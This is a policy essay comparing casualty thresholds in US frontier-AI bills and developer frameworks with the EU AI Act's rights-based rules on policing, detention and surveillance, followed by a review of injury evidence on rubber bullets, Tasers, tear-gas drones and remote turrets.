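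The joke about 49 deaths could be made about any threshold, including a speed limit, and the draft does not make it lawful to kill 49 people. Anthropic could also fairly reply that withdrawing a product from millions of users is the most severe action a regulator can take, so a high threshold suits that power better than it suits a duty to file a report. SB 53 is harder to defend this way because it applies the same thresholds to much lighter duties.

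The complaint about self-interest is stronger because the draft would override some state AI laws. A company may reasonably want a high threshold for federal intervention, or a single national rule instead of many state ones. If it gets both, there may be no federal or state rule for harms below the threshold.

### The developers' own definitions

Developers also set their own thresholds, and OpenAI's are the most explicit. A footnote in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Both figures are far above California's. The framework has no single-incident rule, but OpenAI tracks a type of capability under it only if the resulting harm meets five criteria, and the detention example fits them poorly.

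The harm must be *severe* as the footnote defines it, and 10,000 detentions without injury are not. It must have a *plausible* causal path, which the detentions have. It must be *net new*, meaning that nobody could have caused it at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021. Governments locked up thousands of people long before then, although a model might make doing so much cheaper. The harm must also be *instantaneous or irremediable*, and the detentions meet this criterion because lost time cannot be recovered.

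The remaining criterion, that the harm be *measurable*, fits screening models poorly for a more basic reason. OpenAI tests for capabilities that closely track the potential for harm, such as the ability to help a novice make a pathogen. A screening model can contribute to harm without any dangerous capability, by reading files and ranking people as it might rank job applicants. The harm depends on what the agency does with the ranking, so a test before release would show little about it, however low OpenAI set its severity threshold.

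OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) describes how the company meets its legal obligations, and its figures are close to California's. It covers severe harm, "including" risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. That description omits serious injury, which SB 53 counts alongside death. The omission may be shorthand, since "including" leaves room for injury and OpenAI presents the document as its framework under the California law. Still, someone who relied on this document alone would think the threshold covered only deaths and property damage.

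The governance framework does add harmful manipulation, which need not involve injury. OpenAI defines it as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, for example through election interference or influence campaigns. The document also serves as OpenAI's public summary under the European Union's code of practice, which treats manipulation as a risk in its own right. The sections on cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control set out three tiers of capability with examples, but the section on manipulation has none, so no defined level of manipulative ability would oblige the company to act. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. That is a reasonable view of influence campaigns, which depend on who runs them.

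Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework refers to severe harm without giving a number of deaths or dollars. This undefined threshold could include mass detention, but outsiders cannot check whether the company has applied it. Anthropic's June 2026 policy proposals, on which the October draft builds, also used a general phrase, "significant risk of catastrophic harm", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

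Anthropic has also addressed some non-lethal harm by restricting what customers may do. The company insisted that the Pentagon not use its products for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Trump administration responded by designating it a supply-chain risk, according to a news story reposted as techyes' *Senator schiff anthropic autonomous weapons mass surveillance* (2026). A restriction on use requires no casualty estimate and applies from the first person watched. But a company can change its terms, and a customer can avoid them by going to a competitor; OpenAI signed the deal that Anthropic had resisted.

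| Text | People harmed | Money lost | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property | The developer assesses, publishes and reports |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | The same | The same | The above, plus outside verification and emergency powers |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The same | More than $1 billion in damages | The government may ask a court to block the model |
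| OpenAI, April 2025 | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions in economic damage | The company holds back the model until it has safeguards |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | More than 50 dead | $1 billion in property | The company assesses and reduces the risk |

### Clear numbers

Defenders of narrow thresholds argue that a company needs to know in advance what the law expects of it, and that a judge asked to block a product needs a firmer standard than a general sense of danger. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a blueprint for federal rules because it offers liability for "severe harms" only as a principle and leaves defining a usable standard for later. A duty to prevent "serious interference with liberty" would invite the same objection.

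The argument works best for the thresholds that decide which companies are covered, because a developer can add up its computing operations and revenue before it trains a model. The casualty threshold is harder to apply in advance, since it concerns accidents that have not happened. Nobody can tell from a model's test results whether its worst plausible failure would injure 49 people or 51, so in practice developers ask whether a disaster is possible at all, and the number adds little precision. The threshold is clear only after an incident, when someone has to decide whether the incident was big enough to report.

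Detention can also be counted precisely, so precision is no reason for a threshold to cover injuries but not detention. Officials usually record when custody starts and ends, so a legislature could set a threshold of, say, 100,000 days of wrongful detention. Courts may take years to decide which detentions were wrongful, but a reporting duty could avoid that problem by counting all detentions that a model recommended and officials later reversed. Precision is a much stronger reason for leaving out surveillance and lasting subjection, because neither has an agreed unit of measurement.

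### Attention to the worst outcomes

OpenAI says it sets a high bar so that the most severe risks "receive attention commensurate with their magnitude", and that its other safety work covers many harms below that level. Attention is scarce. The Institute for Security and Technology counts only about five companies working at the frontier, and the federal office that would evaluate their models would need more staff and better tools to keep up with every release. A month spent evaluating screening errors leaves less time for pathogens. If a pandemic could kill millions, even a small reduction in its probability might be worth more than a large improvement in detention software.

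OpenAI's experience with manipulation gives this argument some further support. The company added manipulation to its framework before it had a way to measure it, so the category had little content. A law that listed every serious harm might create many categories with the same problem.

But scarcity justifies only putting the worst risks first, not leaving the others out. A legislature could require the full assessment for mass-casualty risks and a one-page report for large detention errors. Severity cannot explain the single-incident rule either, since a model that killed 25 people in each of 200 separate incidents would kill 5,000 in all and never meet California's threshold. The better argument for the rule is that it makes causes easier to trace and keeps a widely used product from meeting the threshold merely because it has many users. Those advantages are practical, and the June draft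 suggests that legislators can at least consider giving them up.

Politics may explain the level of the thresholds better than any judgment about which harms matter most. *Congress moves at tech pace* guesses that the drafters set them "as low as they think they can get away with", and welcomes having them at all. On this view, police unions and immigration agencies would oppose a bill that also covered detention and surveillance, and it might then fail and protect nobody. This is a serious point about what can pass, but it is little evidence about whether the omitted harms are less important.

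### Other laws for other harms

The most persuasive defence of frontier laws is that they were meant to leave some harms to other laws. A wrongly detained person in the United States can ask a court for release, and can often sue for false imprisonment. Constitutional limits also bind the officials who detained the person, whatever software they used. The June draft divided responsibility in a similar way. According to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, states would have kept their authority over consumer protection, product liability and other harm caused by deployed systems, while the federal government handled the development of frontier models. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) notes that the draft left most businesses that only use AI outside its direct scope.

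In the detention example, this sensibly places responsibility on the agency, which chose to let the model's orders take effect by default and can quickly change that. The developer may not know how its customer is using the model. A rule aimed at agencies would also cover the many detention programmes that use no frontier model.

The older laws also have gaps, because they mostly address one case at a time, after the harm has occurred. A court that frees one detainee may never learn that the same error put 9,999 others in custody, but a developer or agency required to look for patterns could find out. A detainee also has to discover that a model was involved, and SB 53's reports, which might have revealed this, do not cover the subject. Damages are hardest to win from individual federal officers, so the exclusion for lawful federal activity applies where the alternative remedies are among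 the weakest.

The division of labour also depends on the other laws remaining in force. The June draft would have suspended state rules on frontier model development for three years, and a safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A Senate draft in September would have combined a duty of care for AI companies with an override of state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A broad duty of care might have covered some wrongful detention, which would have made the override easier to accept. Press accounts of Anthropic's draft mentioned no comparable duty. The three bills of late 2026 leave stronger state laws in force, so the defence fits them much better than it fits the earlier drafts.

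Leaving a harm to other laws also does not ensure that anyone will write them. Courts have long dealt with false imprisonment, but the law on automated surveillance is unsettled and still being written piecemeal. In 2026, Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced a bill, mentioned by techyes, that would limit the Defense Department's use of AI for mass surveillance of Americans but would not bind city police forces.

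## The European Union's AI Act, a law keyed on rights as well as deaths

The European Union has put much of its law on automated surveillance and detention into one statute, the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The Act protects health, safety and the fundamental rights in the EU's Charter, including liberty, privacy and peaceful assembly. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an official copy of the Act's definitions, defines risk conventionally, by probability and severity. Unlike the American laws, the Act sets no minimum number of casualties.

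The Act also covers more of the people involved. "Providers" develop a system or market it under their own name, and "deployers" use it, so a police force and its software supplier can both have duties. For policing and detention tools, those duties depend mainly on what the system is for. The Act bans some uses and attaches conditions to a list of "high-risk" ones. It is therefore a good test of whether a law can cover non-lethal harm before there is agreement on how to measure it.

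### Banned practices

The bans in Article 5 have applied since 2 February 2025. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says in *Prohibited practices* that their targets include "social control or surveillance practices". Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to *Chapter II*, an independent guide to the article.

Article 5(1)(d), as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, bans systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime "based solely on" profiling or personality traits. Article 5(1)(c) bans social scoring, which means rating people's behaviour and then treating them badly in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to what they did. Of the Article 5 bans, this one comes closest to addressing the harm of living under unchecked power, because a score used everywhere gives whoever keeps it power over people's whole lives.

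Other bans concern face recognition and biometric data. Article 5(1)(e), in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), forbids building face recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or security cameras. Article 5(1)(g) forbids using biometric data to infer a person's race, politics, religion or sexual orientation, although *Article 5* makes an exception for categorising biometric data in law enforcement. Article 5(1)(h) restricts live face recognition by police in public places.

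None of these bans requires an injury, and a police force can break one by scoring a single person. Legislators have also extended the list. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) notes that the final Act contained more bans than the Commission had proposed. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law adopted in July, added bans on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent and on those that make child sexual abuse material. Its preamble justifies the ban on non-consensual sexual images by citing the victims' dignity, autonomy and private life, and lasting psychological harm.

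### High-risk uses

Annex III lists the high-risk uses. Point 1 covers biometrics in any setting, point 6 policing, point 7 migration and borders, and point 8 the courts. Statewatch's *Annex I*, a plain summary by the civil liberties group, includes lie detectors, tools that weigh evidence and tools that predict reoffending. The European Commission has published examples for policing and, in *Migration, asylum and border control management*, for borders. The table draws mainly on these sources.

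| Use | Treatment | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting crime from a person's profile alone | Banned | Article 5(1)(d) |
| Predicting reoffending from a criminal record | High-risk | Annex III, point 6(d) |
| Ranking visa applicants by the risk that they will overstay | High-risk | Annex III, point 7(b) |
| Tracking identified people in a migration detention centre | High-risk | Annex III, point 7(d) |
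| Live face recognition at a border crossing | High-risk | Annex III, point 7(d) |
| Live face recognition by police in a public street | Banned, with exceptions | Article 5(1)(h) |
| Searching recorded footage for a face | High-risk | Annex III, point 1(a) |
| Predicting which streets will have burglaries | Neither | Outside point 6 |
| Reading number plates to find particular vehicles | Neither | Outside points 1 and 6 |
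| Spotting unusual movement without identifying anyone | Neither | Outside point 6 |

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Under Article 14, the system must be designed so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, resist habitually trusting its output, and override it. Under Article 27, a public body must assess the effect on people's rights before it first uses the system.

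In the earlier example, an agency wrongly detains 10,000 people on a model's advice. If the agency screens migrants, point 7(b) probably covers the model, and both the developer and the agency would have to consider wrongful detention before the first arrest. This would be true even if the model were not a frontier model and an official could cancel each order. The Commission gives the high-risk label to a tool that scores detained young suspects, even though the tool "does not autonomously make decisions". The Act thus covers recommendations that officials weigh as well as those they follow by default.

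The Act may still not cover some detention tools. Under the Act, an AI system must infer how to produce its outputs, and the Commission says that a rules engine is not an AI system, although combining one with an AI module can make the whole set-up high-risk. A program that only adds up points under fixed rules may therefore fall outside the Act, even if officials detain many people based on its scores.

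Article 7 lets the Commission add uses to Annex III within its existing areas without a new law. The Commission must consider how many people a use could harm, how much power the deployer has over them and whether the outcome can be reversed. These factors resemble the UN's test of scale, scope and irremediability. Under Article 7, an outcome that harms fundamental rights does not count as easily reversible.

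### Serious incidents

Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to national authorities. Article 3(49) defines these as incidents or malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious harm to property or the environment, or an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The definition also includes "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights", and it sets no minimum number of victims for any of these outcomes.

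Article 73 gives a provider 15 days to report most serious incidents, 10 days to report a death, and two days to report a "widespread infringement", which can consist of one operator breaking the law in the same way in at least three member states at once. Many small breaches can therefore require a faster report than a death does. California's rule, by contrast, does not add up harm across separate incidents.

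The definition still covers rights violations less fully than deaths. A death counts whether or not anyone broke the law, but a detention that causes no physical or psychiatric injury counts only if it breached an obligation under EU law. EU law limits immigration detention, so unlawful immigration detention would probably qualify. National law governs most criminal custody, so a mistaken arrest for burglary might not qualify unless it also broke EU rules on, say, personal data. The provider also has to recognise the breach within days, well before a court is likely to rule on it.

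### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The Act's rules on general-purpose models are the part that most resembles the American laws. They put extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which Article 3(65) ties to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Developers can meet these duties by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). Independent experts led the drafting of its safety chapter, and they call the code a voluntary tool in a statement republished by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute.

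The code names four systemic risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of human control over a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

The first three also appear in California's law. Only the description of manipulation mentions fundamental rights, and none of the four mentions detention or surveillance.

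Besides assessing the four named risks, developers must list other risks that might be systemic, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also explains. Appendix 1.1 makes fundamental rights one of five types of risk to consider, and its examples include privacy, freedom of expression, discrimination and "concentration of power". In a March 2025 letter published by CDT (2025), civil society groups complained that the third draft included fundamental rights only "on an informational basis". The final text is somewhat firmer, because developers must draw on the examples when making their list. But a developer can still consider a risk to rights and conclude that it isn't systemic.

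That conclusion would often be correct for detention, because the code treats a risk as systemic only if it is specific to high-impact capabilities, and a much weaker model can rank case files. OpenAI's framework has a similar difficulty, but in Europe the high-risk rules can cover the detention tool directly. Concentration of power fits the code better, since a small group might need a very capable model to replace the officials who could otherwise refuse the group's orders.

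The code's reporting rules address rights more specifically. A developer that suspects its model contributed to a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or to serious harm to someone's mental or physical health, must report it within 15 days. The limit for a death is 10 days. Both limits apply even if the model contributed only indirectly.

### Exemptions for armies, security services and police

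Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces Article 2(3), which exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever uses them. The Act therefore does not cover an army's rubber-bullet drone or an intelligence agency's system for watching a whole population. Because the exemption requires exclusive use, the Act would apply to a police force that borrowed the agency's system to investigate ordinary crime. But governments often justify surveillance on national security grounds, and the people being watched may be unable to find out which purpose it serves.

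A police drone that fired rubber bullets at protesters would not have this exemption, but it might not count as high-risk. Nothing in point 6 of Annex III concerns the use of force. According to the Commission, a drone that detects armed people at a crime scene falls outside point 6(a), and software that detects running or raised arms falls outside point 6 altogether. A drone that chose its targets by how they moved would probably fall under Annex III only if it also used biometrics or profiled individuals. The Act therefore puts more conditions on software that predicts reoffending than on software that decides whom to shoot with a rubber bullet, though national law on police use of force would still apply.

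JD Supra's *Prohibited AI Practices* sets out the three exceptions to the ban on live face recognition. Police may use it to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also use it to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life or physical safety. Finally, they may use it to look for suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

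A member state must first pass a law allowing such use, and a court or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. In an emergency, police can start first and request approval within 24 hours. A match alone cannot justify a decision that harms a person legally. These are serious safeguards for the person on the watchlist, but they do less for everyone else, because the cameras have to scan every passing face to find one suspect. People who avoid a protest because of the cameras may not care whose face the police are looking for.

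The ban also covers only live identification. When police search recorded footage for a suspect, Article 26(10) requires approval within 48 hours, and it waives this requirement for the first identification of a potential suspect based on objective facts linked to the crime. The definition of "real-time" includes short delays, so police cannot avoid the ban by waiting a minute, but they can record a march and search the footage the next day under the looser rules.

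### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amended Article 113 delays them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 111(2) exempts a system already in service when the duties begin, unless its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. According to the amending law's preamble, one sale before the duties begin also exempts later copies of the same model. A company could thus sell a police force a detention-scoring tool in November 2027 and sell unchanged copies to other forces for more than two years before the duties applied. Under Article 111(1), AI components of the EU's large databases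 on visas, asylum and borders have until the end of 2030 to comply if they enter service before August 2027.

Until the high-risk duties apply, any penalty under the Act for a police or surveillance tool would have to rest on the bans. The reporting duty in Article 73 also covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify them do not start until December 2027, so regulators will collect few reports of rights breaches through it before then.

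Enforcement against the state may remain difficult after that. Article 99(8) lets each country decide how far its regulators can fine public authorities, so the €35 million figure may not apply to a police force. The amended Article 75 gives the Commission's AI Office sole authority over some systems built on general-purpose models, but not those that police and border authorities provide themselves. National regulators have to supervise these, and according to the amending law's preamble, governments have been slow to set up such regulators.

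### Vagueness and cost

Duties based on rights are less precise than numerical thresholds. Nobody can say exactly when a camera network interferes too much with freedom of assembly. Article 9 requires a provider to foresee risks to dozens of Charter rights, and two careful assessors might reach different conclusions. Official guidance has also come late. The European Commission published its guidelines on the bans two days after the bans took effect. Article 6(5) set a deadline of February 2026 for guidelines on high-risk uses, but the Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) was still out for consultation in May.

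The Act avoids much of this difficulty by listing uses, which makes it clearer which systems are covered than a casualty threshold would. Legislators used rights to decide what to list, but a police force can check whether its reoffending score is on the list without measuring the score's effect on privacy.

A list of high-risk uses has awkward boundaries. The Commission regards border software as high-risk if it uses number-plate data to flag a named traveller, but not if it selects a vehicle for technical inspection because its journey was unusually long. The second system stays off the list even if guards routinely check the passengers as well. An agency that wanted to avoid the duties for high-risk systems could describe its software as a tool for selecting vehicles to inspect.

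EU legislators agree with part of the complaint about cost. In the amending law's preamble, they write that the burden was heavier than expected and that keeping the August 2026 date risked a significant rise in costs. But they blame the late arrival of technical standards and national regulators, and do not single out the duty to protect rights. The EU also postponed the rules for AI in regulated products by a year, although those rules deal largely with physical safety.

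The preamble adds that the changes do not reduce the level of protection the Act seeks to achieve. That may be true of the eventual rules, but people detained on a tool's recommendation before those rules apply will not have their protection. The law also weakened a duty that bears on default decisions. Article 4 used to require organisations to take measures to ensure that staff sufficiently understood AI, and now requires only measures to support that understanding. The change makes compliance less costly, especially for small firms, but an official who does not understand a tool is more likely to accept whatever it recommends.

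Bans are easier to introduce because nobody has to write a technical standard first. The two bans on sexual images took effect on 2 December 2026, less than five months after the EU adopted them in the same law that postponed the high-risk duties.

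## Rubber bullets, Tasers and tear gas, by hand and by drone

A police drone that fires rubber bullets into a protest could fall outside both the Geneva talks and the European high-risk rules. The injuries such a weapon causes are easier to establish than the law that applies to it, because police and soldiers have fired rubber bullets at crowds since 1970 and doctors have treated the wounded. Almost all of this evidence comes from weapons that a person aimed and fired.

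### Injuries from rubber and plastic bullets

Rubber bullets, plastic bullets and beanbag rounds are kinetic impact projectiles, which stop people by hitting them. In *Death, injury and disability from kinetic impact projectiles in crowd-control settings*, Haar, Iacopino and colleagues (2017) searched for every study of these injuries published since 1990. The 26 that met their criteria cover 1,984 people, most of them young men, in places such as the Palestinian territories, Northern Ireland, Kashmir and the United States. Fifty-three people died and 300 were permanently disabled, so counting only deaths would miss almost six disabled people for every death.

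The outcome depended heavily on where the projectile hit. Of 310 eye injuries, 261 caused permanent blindness, while only 7 of 738 injuries to the arms and legs caused permanent disability. Most police protocols tell officers to aim at the lower limbs from a safe distance. But Haar and colleagues note that officers may fire from much closer, that nobody has properly validated the safe distances, and that the projectiles are inaccurate from further away. Several of the studies describe injuries to bystanders.

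These figures do not measure the risk to a person hit by a rubber bullet, because people with only bruises rarely enter medical studies and some of the studies looked only at the worst cases. Seventeen of the 53 deaths come from an Israeli series of deaths only, and 154 of the 300 disabilities come from one study of eye patients, all of whom were permanently disabled. A study of 612 people at a small hospital in Gaza recorded one death and no permanent disabilities. UCSF Ophthalmology's *Increasing Eye Injuries during Social Justice Marches* applies what appear to be the review's percentages to everyone "struck by rubber bullets", which the data do not support. Haar and colleagues say their findings cannot give a precise estimate of how common these injuries are.

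Better data would have to come from the weapons' manufacturers and the police who use them. According to Haar and colleagues, manufacturers are not required to record injuries, and most countries have no law requiring police to do so, although some forces record deaths. *Risks and regulation of rubber scattershot in Switzerland* warns that under-reporting may prolong the use of these weapons and lead police to use them more freely.

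A hospital in Chile came closer to a full count. In October 2019, protests over transport fares in Santiago grew into nationwide unrest, and police fired shotgun cartridges that each held twelve 8-millimetre balls. *Ocular trauma by kinetic impact projectiles during civil unrest in Chile* (Rodríguez, Peña and colleagues, 2020) covers the records of all 259 patients who came to the national eye trauma centre over about six weeks. Projectiles were the suspected cause in 182 cases, 15 of them in patients under 18. Of those 182 patients, 90 were blind or severely visually impaired in the injured eye at their first examination, and surgeons removed the contents of 13 eyes.

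Only the 13 removals are certain to have caused permanent blindness, because the researchers had no later measurements of the other patients' sight. But the centre saw only about three-quarters of the country's cases in that period. *Psychological Experiences of Ocular Trauma and Traumatic Dental Injury Victims* reports 460 severe eye injuries nationwide between October and December.

The Chilean police described the balls as rubber, but a chemical analysis found that they were only 20% rubber, with silica, barium sulphate and lead among the other materials. Rodríguez and colleagues conclude that balls this hard could rupture an eye even from 30 metres, the distance at which officers were supposed to fire. The police director restricted the projectiles on 10 November and a wider ban followed on 19 November, but the centre recorded nine more cases after the ban.

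Many officers caused these 182 injuries over six weeks, so a single-incident rule like California's might treat them as dozens of incidents, each too small to count.

### The ban on blinding lasers

In October 1995 the parties to the CCW, the convention under which states now argue over the word "lethal", agreed to ban a weapon because of a non-lethal injury. Protocol IV prohibits laser weapons designed to permanently blind the naked eye or an eye with glasses, and it prohibits transferring them. The ban has no minimum number of victims, and states agreed to it before such lasers came into general use, without waiting for injury figures like Chile's.

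The protocol defines permanent blindness as an irreversible, uncorrectable and seriously disabling loss of vision, with acuity worse than 20/200 measured using both eyes. Its drafters had to define only one injury, whereas the Red Cross later tried to grade wounds from weapons in general.

Most of the Chilean patients would not meet this definition, even if a laser had injured them. All but one were injured in only one eye, and someone with one healthy eye can still see too well to meet it. The ban also covers only lasers designed to blind people, not a military rangefinder that blinds someone by accident, and a rubber bullet that destroys an eye is more like the rangefinder. Like the rest of the convention, the protocol does not apply to police outside armed conflict.

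The protocol is good evidence that states can ban a weapon because it causes non-fatal injuries, but the conditions were unusually favourable because doctors could measure the injury and few armies had to give up a weapon they relied on. Rubber bullets are much more firmly established. Haar and colleagues report that manufacturers in many countries produce more than 75 types of bullet and launcher.

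Some defenders of blinding lasers argued that it is better to be blind than dead. People make the same argument for rubber bullets and Tasers, and it holds when the weapon replaces a gun. But if an officer uses one where talking would have worked, it causes an injury without preventing a death.

### Whether Tasers replace guns

A Taser fires two darts on wires and passes a current through the person they hit, which makes the muscles contract involuntarily. Most people suffer minor injuries or none, but the shock is extremely painful and more than 200 people have died after being shocked. *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Force* (Ba and Grogger, 2018) reports these figures as background to its study of what happened when the Chicago Police Department gave Tasers to its patrol officers.

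In Chicago, only police sergeants and field training officers had Tasers until March 2010. The department then issued about 400 to patrol officers, aiming for one in each car. Ba and Grogger compared the change in patrol officers' use of force with the change among the sergeants and trainers, who had Tasers throughout. This comparison removes the effect of anything else, such as a rise in crime, that affected both groups equally. The data cover 36,112 incidents from 2005 to 2015, of which 733 involved a firearm.

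In late 2012 the department bought a new model and retrained its officers with material that included more on health risks and legal liability. The table gives the estimated effect of the 2010 change before and after the retraining, in incidents per 100 patrol officers per month.

| Outcome | March 2010 to August 2012 | September 2012 to December 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Taser used | +0.52 | +0.51 |
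| Firearm used | +0.02, not significant | −0.02, not significant |
| Any force used | +0.28, borderline | −0.38 |
| Officer injured | −0.08, not significant | −0.23 |
| Civilian injured | +0.07, not significant | −0.09, not significant |

At first, Tasers mostly added to the force police used, and the total rose by about 10%. After the retraining, they replaced other kinds of force, both milder and harsher, and the total was about 14% lower than it would otherwise have been. Ba and Grogger take this as a sign that training matters, but they can't isolate its effect because the department retrained everyone at the same time.

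Neither period shows a significant fall in the use of firearms, and Ba and Grogger (2019) confirmed this in *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Firearms*. Tasers could still affect shootings, however. Before the change, patrol officers used firearms in only about 0.05 incidents per 100 officers per month, and the margin of error for the later period includes both a fall of more than four-fifths and a rise of about a fifth.

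The same figures show that patrol officers used Tasers in about 0.55 incidents per 100 officers per month after the change. Even if Tasers had replaced every use of a firearm, about nine in ten of those incidents would have been ones where officers had not previously used a gun. The data are also limited because they come from officers' own reports, leave out juveniles and do not show how bad an injury was.

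Earlier research is more favourable to Tasers. Ba and Grogger describe a training exercise in which Sousa and colleagues confronted officers with a potentially lethal threat. Seventeen of the 32 officers without Tasers used their guns, compared with 7 of the 32 who had Tasers. This is direct evidence that officers will use an alternative to shooting, but the sample was small and the danger was simulated. Most earlier studies also found that Tasers reduced injuries per incident, especially to police. That finding depends partly on what counts as an injury. Kaminski and colleagues, also cited by Ba and Grogger, found that 32% of people were injured when police used a Taser, or 81% if puncture wounds from the darts are counted.

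Ariel, Lawes and colleagues (2019), in *The “Less-Than-Lethal Weapons Effect”*, tested whether carrying a Taser changes how often police officers use force of any kind. From June 2016 to June 2017, in the City of London, the capital's financial district, they randomly assigned 400 shifts to include an officer with a Taser and 400 to go without. Compared with officers on the shifts without Tasers, officers carrying one used force 48% more often, and colleagues working alongside them without one used force 19% more often. The trial could show little about shootings, because British frontline officers seldom carry guns.

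But officers fired a Taser only twice during the trial. The extra force therefore came from other methods, which can be as mild as handcuffing. The University of Cambridge reports that injuries to suspects did not increase. Ariel and colleagues attribute the result to a "weapons effect", in which the sight of a weapon makes some suspects more aggressive and officers respond with more force. They suggest keeping the Taser out of sight.

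Because the researchers assigned shifts at random, the trial is fairly strong evidence that Tasers led to more force, but it is weaker evidence for the explanation. Officers were assaulted six times during Taser shifts and three times during the others, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about half the time if Tasers had no effect on assaults. Officers with a Taser may instead have been more willing to step in. In PoliticsHome's *Federation responds to Cambridge University and City of London Police Taser research*, a police federation objected that the City of London Police is a small force with unusual duties. That is a good reason not to assume the same effect in other cities, but it does not explain the difference between shifts within the City.

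### Remote turrets and drones

Ba and Grogger's model from the Chicago study can also be applied to remote weapons. In the model, an officer chooses between talking, physical force and a gun by weighing how long each takes, who might get hurt and the chance of punishment. An operator in a control room is in almost no physical danger, so they have less reason to shoot in self-defence. But that safety also makes force less risky for the operator compared with talking, and nobody yet knows which effect is larger.

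None of the systems in the table chooses a person and attacks without a human command.

| System | What the machine does | What a person decides | Harm on record | Harm that critics fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tear-gas drones | Carry gas over a crowd and release it | Where to fly and when to release | Exposure of whole crowds to gas | Use against peaceful protests |
| West Bank turrets | Track a target and time the shot | Whom to shoot, and with what | Residents' reports of repeated gassing | Hacking, misuse, live ammunition |
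| Axon's Taser drone, never deployed | Launch at the sound of gunfire | Whether to fire | None | Constant surveillance, shocks to the wrong people |
| School drones | Fly under remote control and send back video | Whether to launch, whom to follow and when to spray | None in a real shooting | Hitting a fleeing pupil or a police officer |

Israeli forces dropped tear gas from drones on protesters at the Gaza border fence in 2018, and police in the Indian state of Haryana did the same to protesting farmers in 2024. Operators on the ground controlled the drones in both cases. A drone can carry gas past the front line of a protest to people further back, and the operator cannot confine the gas to those who are throwing stones. Gas weapons can also do lasting damage. Tear gas or pepper gas was the suspected cause of injury for 36 of the Chilean eye patients, though police there did not use drones.

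In 2022 the Israeli army installed a remote-controlled turret over a checkpoint on Shuhada Street in Hebron, in the occupied West Bank. VICE's *Israel Deploys AI-Powered Turret in the West Bank* describes it as a pilot project for dispersing crowds. The army also put two turrets on a guard tower above the Al-Aroub refugee camp. They fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets, according to McNeil's *Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank* (2022).

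A soldier picks a person on a screen, chooses the munition and can lock the turret onto a particular part of the body. Software then tracks the person and fires only after allowing for wind, distance and speed. Although the software controls the exact moment of the shot, the turret is not an autonomous system, because a soldier chooses each target.

Residents of Al-Aroub told McNeil that the turrets fire without warning and have repeatedly covered the camp in gas, so people keep their doors and windows shut. These accounts are evidence that the turrets harm everyone living there, including people who never joined a protest. McNeil gives no count of injuries, so the report can't be used to compare the turrets with soldiers who fire the same munitions by hand. The activist Issa Amro said that people in Hebron also feared misuse or hacking, and resented what they saw as a weapons test on civilians.

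Axon, which makes the Taser, planned a drone armed with one. Its AI ethics board spent more than a year considering the idea, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). In spring 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against even a narrow trial, in which police would have used the drone only where it might let them avoid firing a gun.

On 2 June, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a much larger plan to station the drones in schools and other public places, along with continuously streaming cameras. *Ethics Team Scuttles Taser Drone* reports that a drone would have launched automatically when an AI-enabled microphone detected gunfire. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, had said that humans would remain responsible for each decision to use force.

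Nine board members resigned four days later. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they objected that the plan would harm communities that police already watch too closely and had no realistic chance of solving the problem of mass shootings. Smith replied that they had left before the company could address their technical questions, according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*. Axon stopped the project but later bought a military drone maker.

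The board's emphasis on surveillance makes sense, because most schools would never have a shooting, but the cameras would have recorded pupils every day. A casualty count would include a pupil the drone injured but not the thousands the cameras recorded.

Mithril Defense, an Austin company, has since put drones without Tasers in schools. Some reports call the company Campus Guardian Angel, after its product. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Schools are adding pepper-spraying drones to help combat active shooters* (2026) counted at least nine schools due to receive them, three in Florida, five in Georgia and one in Colorado. Deltona High School in Florida was the first to install them, and *Drones to Stop School Shootings* (Blad, 2026) reports plans for 39 drones there.

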